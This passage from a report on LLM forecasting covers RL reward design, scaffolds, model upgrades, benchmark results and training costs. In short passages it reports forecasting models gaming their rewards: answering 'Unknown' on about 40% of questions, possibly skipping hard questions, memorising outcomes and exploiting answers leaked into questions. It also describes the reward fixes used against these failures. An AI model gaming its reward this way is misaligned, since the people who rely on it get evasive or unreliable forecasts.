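**Extreme probabilities.** When Turtel and colleagues used GRPO with the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of 0.000 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press event, and its output described the chance as "almost zero". Without the division, only 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme.

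The version without the division had a different problem. Some answers switched between English and Chinese mid-sentence, and others had missing words. The reward depended only on the final number, so it did not discourage such errors. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for stray foreign text, gibberish and missing explanations, which reduced the problem but did not remove it.

**Missing answers.** The reward also has to cover attempts that give no usable probability. If such an attempt earned the same as a forecast of 50%, a model could learn to skip questions on which it expected to do worse than that. The usual solution is to give these attempts the worst possible score. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes a logarithmic reward that gives valid forecasts no less than about −6.9 and invalid ones −8. A reward based on the Brier score needs no added minimum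 because it can't go below −1. Mantic found that training was more stable with the Brier score than with the logarithmic score, probably for the same reason.

When Chandak and colleagues rewarded OpenForecaster with a Brier score for open-ended answers, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence on about 40% of questions. Under this score, an answer stated with probability q earns 2q − q² if it is right and −q² if it is wrong. A guess that has a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, therefore earns only 0.0025 on average, while "Unknown" with zero confidence earns zero. Adding one point for every correct answer raises the guess's average to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the model still earns the most on average by stating its true confidence. Rewarding only correctness made the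 model badly overconfident.

**Memorized outcomes.** Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in the order the events happened. Repeated passes through the questions led to severe overfitting, because the model began to memorize the answers.

### What RL requires

RL takes far more resolved questions than most people have. AlphaBet managed with 1,028 events by using several dates for each, but the other three projects used 10,000 or more. A company that wants a model to forecast its sales deals may have only a few hundred past ones.

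Generating questions from news is one way around this. Chandak and colleagues started with about 248,000 articles, had one model write up to three questions about each, and had another check them. Of some 745,000 questions, 52,183 were kept. Many of the rest had ambiguous answers or did not follow from the article. More than 40% of the questions that passed the first checks contained the answer, and the second model rewrote or discarded them. Training without that step made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question. The model did better when trained on 10,000 questions that had passed all the checks than on 30,000 that had only had leaked answers removed.

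The questions also have to be about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, so there is little training material for a new model. By December 2026, a model with a June 2026 cutoff has about five months of usable events. Lee and colleagues add that a model trained on events from one short period can learn the wrong lessons. For example, a model trained on economic forecasts during a boom may do badly in a downturn.

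Like supervised fine-tuning, RL requires access to the model's weights. Mantic did not need its own hardware because it used Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab service that trains open models for customers. Someone without access to the weights can still recalibrate the model's forecasts, which takes far fewer resolved questions than RL.

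## Switching to a newer model, and what each method costs

While a team collects a thousand resolved questions for reinforcement learning, AI companies keep releasing new models, and one of these may forecast better with no extra work than the team's own model will after training. It is therefore worth checking how much a different model would improve forecasts before working on a prompt, a scaffold or a training run.

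### A scaffold, training and a stronger model on one test

Ye and colleagues compared all three options on the 230 events of Forecast-Dojo and on 343 questions from FutureX, another forecasting benchmark. Every system searched the same news archive with the same tools. The table shows multi-class Brier scores, where lower is better.

| System | Forecast-Dojo (95% interval) | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
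| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.731 (0.685–0.777) | 0.612 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with Murphy's belief-state scaffold | 0.671 (0.630–0.711) | 0.592 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's training | 0.765 (0.719–0.809) | 0.583 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with AlphaBet's training | 0.626 (0.574–0.677) | 0.528 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained, low reasoning effort | 0.656 (0.598–0.714) | 0.564 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, untrained, high reasoning effort | 0.624 (0.573–0.675) | 0.497 |

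On Forecast-Dojo, switching to Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort improved the score by 0.107, and AlphaBet's training improved it by 0.105. On FutureX, the switch did somewhat better than the training. Raising Claude's reasoning effort from low to high improved the score by 0.032, about half as much as the scaffold did, and only requires changing a setting.

With only 230 events, the intervals are wide. The interval for Murphy's scaffold overlaps those of both the untrained model and AlphaBet, so its place between them is uncertain. A paired comparison might settle the order.

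Ye and colleagues scored the average of the scaffold's four forecasts but scored the other systems' forecasts one at a time. Some of the scaffold's gain of 0.060 therefore probably came from averaging.

Newer models can also reach AlphaBet's level without training. In the original Forecast-Dojo study, the best untrained closed model scored 0.554 on the same events, although that study used its own copy of the news archive. Every system in the table did worse than Polymarket's crowd forecast. On geometric average, the crowd gave the eventual outcome about 1.4 times as much probability as Claude at high effort, 1.5 times as much as AlphaBet and twice as much as the untrained GLM-4.5-Air.

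### Why OpenForecaster's training did not carry over

OpenForecaster's training method had worked well for a model that answered from a few supplied articles. Ye and colleagues repeated it on GLM-4.5-Air with 52,183 new questions, and the trained model scored worse on Forecast-Dojo than the original. They attribute this to training with fixed articles, which made the model search less than it had before.

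The answer format may matter as much. OpenForecaster learns to give one answer and a confidence level. To score it on questions with several options, Ye and colleagues assigned that confidence to the option it chose and split the remaining probability evenly among the others.

Suppose eight people could become prime minister of country X, and the evidence supports 45% for the favourite, 35% for the runner-up and 20% shared among the other six. If a model can only output the favourite and its 45%, the remaining 55% is split evenly among the other seven, so the runner-up gets about 8%. This raises the model's expected Brier score by 0.086, more than twice the 0.034 by which the trained OpenForecaster lagged behind the untrained model.

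Two other results fit this explanation. The trained model's top answer was right slightly more often than the untrained model's (42.8% against 41.6%), and the trained model had the better Brier score on FutureX, where it answered in the benchmark's own format. The training may have taught it something useful that the Forecast-Dojo test could not measure well.

### What newer models have added elsewhere

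On the 498 ForecastBench questions, OpenAI's o3 by itself scored 0.1221, an improvement of about 0.011 over the best earlier AI system, from 2024, which scored 0.133. Alur and colleagues then added search, repeated forecasts and recalibration to o3, which improved the score by another 0.0145. The new model and the whole scaffold thus improved the score by similar amounts.

They also tried several models in the same pipeline, without the supervisor, on their 1,610 harder market questions.

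| Model in the pipeline | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.1485 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.1456 |
| GPT-5 | 0.1412 |
| o3 | 0.1242 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1195 |

Without the pipeline, o3 scored 0.1324, which was better than GPT-4o did even with a scaffold. But GPT-5 did much worse than o3, which OpenAI had released about four months earlier. A newer model is not always a better forecaster, so the only way to know is to test it. Claude Sonnet 4's lead is doubtful because its training data may cover some of the events.

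Mantic, which sells forecasts from its own scaffold, wrote in a post for Thinking Machines Lab that the rise in AI forecasting scores came mainly from better off-the-shelf models and that better scaffolds accelerated it.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a series of bots that use different models but nearly the same simple prompt and a news service. A bot using o1 came first among all entrants in early 2025, and one using o3 came second the following quarter. In spring 2026, none of the 65 bots reached the top ten, and only one reached the top 20. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers after its autumn 2025 tournament and concluded that scaffolds make a much larger difference once everyone uses leading models. So a simple bot with a new model can beat more elaborate systems until their developers switch to that model too.

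### Medprompt and o1

Medicine had an earlier example of a new model overtaking a clever method. In 2023, Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft asked whether GPT-4, a general model, could match Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. Their method, Medprompt, has three parts:

1. It finds worked examples similar to the exam question.
2. It uses reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for those examples itself.
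3. It asks the question several times with the answer options in a different order and takes a vote.

GPT-4, a general model, correctly answered 90.2% of a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams when prompted with Medprompt. Med-PaLM 2, which had specialist medical training, answered 86.5% correctly.

In late 2024, the Microsoft team tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. Even with a plain prompt, it outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt, and adding worked examples lowered its scores. Voting over several answers still helped, but it was expensive. GPT-4o was cheaper and remained a sensible choice where cost mattered.

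Leading models now reason by default, so they already do much of what Medprompt's second part was for. The voting remains more useful because it removes random errors with any model. Exam questions like these have become too easy to distinguish between the best systems, and harder tests use rare cases.

### Gains in training compute and in months

In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common measure for such improvements, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is how many times more training computation a model would need to improve as much as it does with the method. For example, if a search tool makes a model perform as well as one trained with five times as much computation, the gain is 5. Most of the methods they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20.

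The measure requires a series of similar models with known training compute, which developers of leading models now rarely publish. A plain model is also hard to define when every released model has had extensive further training.

Forecasting gains can also be expressed, more roughly, in months of model progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* estimates that models improve by about 0.016 Brier points a year on ForecastBench, which the institute runs. Dividing the gains Alur and colleagues report by that rate gives the following:

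| Method | Brier gain on ForecastBench | Equivalent model progress |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.0042 | 3 months |
| Recalibrating the average | 0.0064 | 5 months |
| Agentic search instead of no search | 0.0090 | 7 months |
| The complete system instead of o3 alone | 0.0145 | 11 months |

These figures are approximate because the yearly rate comes from different questions and is adjusted for their difficulty. The gains overlap, so adding them up would overstate the total. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models about six months behind specialized forecasting systems, which is shorter than 11 months but of the same order of magnitude.

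A method whose gain equals seven months of model progress may still help the models released after that. The next model will also lack recent news, so search should help it too. A belief state is less certain to help, since it improved two Gemini models but not GPT-5.4.

### AI forecasters at the end of 2026

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on standard questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system, the highest ranked, combines several models with search and a final review by another model.

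The human forecasts in that comparison are old. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, while the AI systems answered an entirely different set. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty to compare them. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute that runs ForecastBench also says that its extrapolation is becoming less reliable, and it planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

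Metaculus compares the median forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best bots on the same questions, choosing the bots by their results on other questions. A score of 0 means a tie, and a negative score means that the professionals did better. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026 (Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 1 December 2026). The last two gaps are well within the range of chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

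A bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, which is open to everyone, on 20 August 2026, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. These interim standings come from *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Prediction markets are harder to beat. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of 11 August. On market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price given in their own prompt, and none was significantly better after correction for multiple tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. AuditForecast did beat Polymarket prices in its live test, but many of its questions suited a statistical model. For most questions with an active market, the freely available price is still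 the forecast to beat.

### What each method costs

Every method needs some questions with known answers, if only to check that it works. Beyond that, the costs differ greatly.

| Method | Resolved questions needed | Work before first use | Model calls per answer | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording the prompt | For testing only | Hours | One | Test again |
| Prompt optimizer | Roughly 100 to 350 | Up to several thousand attempts | One | Search again |
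| Agentic search | For testing only | Connecting a search service | About a dozen | Usually carries over |
| Averaging ten forecasts | For testing only | Very little | Ten times as many | Carries over |
| Recalibration | Perhaps a few hundred | Minutes | No extra calls | Refit the formula |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Usually thousands | Weeks of preparing examples | No extra calls | Train again |
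| RL on outcomes | 1,000 to 10,000 or more | Weeks, plus heavy computing | No extra calls | Train again |
| Newer model | For testing only | Minutes | No extra calls, often a higher price | – |

The times are rough estimates. With public code, building a scaffold can take very little work. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the best open-source bot came 11th out of 173. It takes the median of forecasts by several leading models.

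Most of the cost of a scaffold comes from running it for each answer. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes using a scaffold as much like using any other AI, but slower and more expensive. If one forecast costs $1, averaging ten costs $10 per question. Averaging five brings most of the gain for $5, and recalibration costs almost nothing.

Training has the opposite pattern, with a large cost at the start. Ye and colleagues' main training run occupied 136 high-end graphics processors for about 62 hours, or some 8,400 processor-hours. The trained GLM-4.5-Air then scored about the same on Forecast-Dojo as Claude Sonnet 4.6. On that test, training pays only if the smaller model is cheaper to run, and the number of forecasts needed to recover the cost is

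break-even = training cost / (cost per forecast of the stronger model − cost per forecast of the trained model)

The prices in this example are round assumptions, so a reader should replace them with current ones:

1. At $3 per processor-hour, training costs about $25,300.
2. A forecast takes 13 model calls, each adding 3,000 tokens to the context. The model reads the whole context on every call, so it reads 3,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 13) = 273,000 tokens. It also writes 10,000.
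3. The stronger model costs $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, which makes $0.97 per forecast.
4. The trained model costs a tenth as much, or $0.10.
5. The saving is $0.87 per forecast, so training pays for itself after about 29,000 forecasts.

Someone who makes 100 forecasts a month would take 24 years to break even. If the provider charges a tenth of the usual price for repeated text, which makes up most of the tokens read, the stronger model's cost falls to $0.34 and the break-even point rises to about 83,000 forecasts. The calculation also leaves out salaries and failed runs. Ye and colleagues trained several other versions for comparison, and the one with a notebook took 2.3 times as long per step.

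The owner also has to reach the break-even point before the trained model is out of date. If a better model makes it obsolete after six months, the owner needs about 160 forecasts a day to break even at 29,000, or about 460 a day to break even at 83,000.

Training on outcomes also has to wait for new events to happen. For GLM-4.5-Air, released in July 2025, the training events ran until February 2026. At the ForecastBench rate, leading models improve by about 0.009 in seven months. Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026, matched the trained model on Forecast-Dojo without any forecasting training.

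Scaffolds and prompts need upkeep too, because a prompt optimized for one model can make another model's forecasts worse. After each upgrade, it is worth testing the new model with and without the old scaffolds and prompts, since some may now add expense without improving the results.
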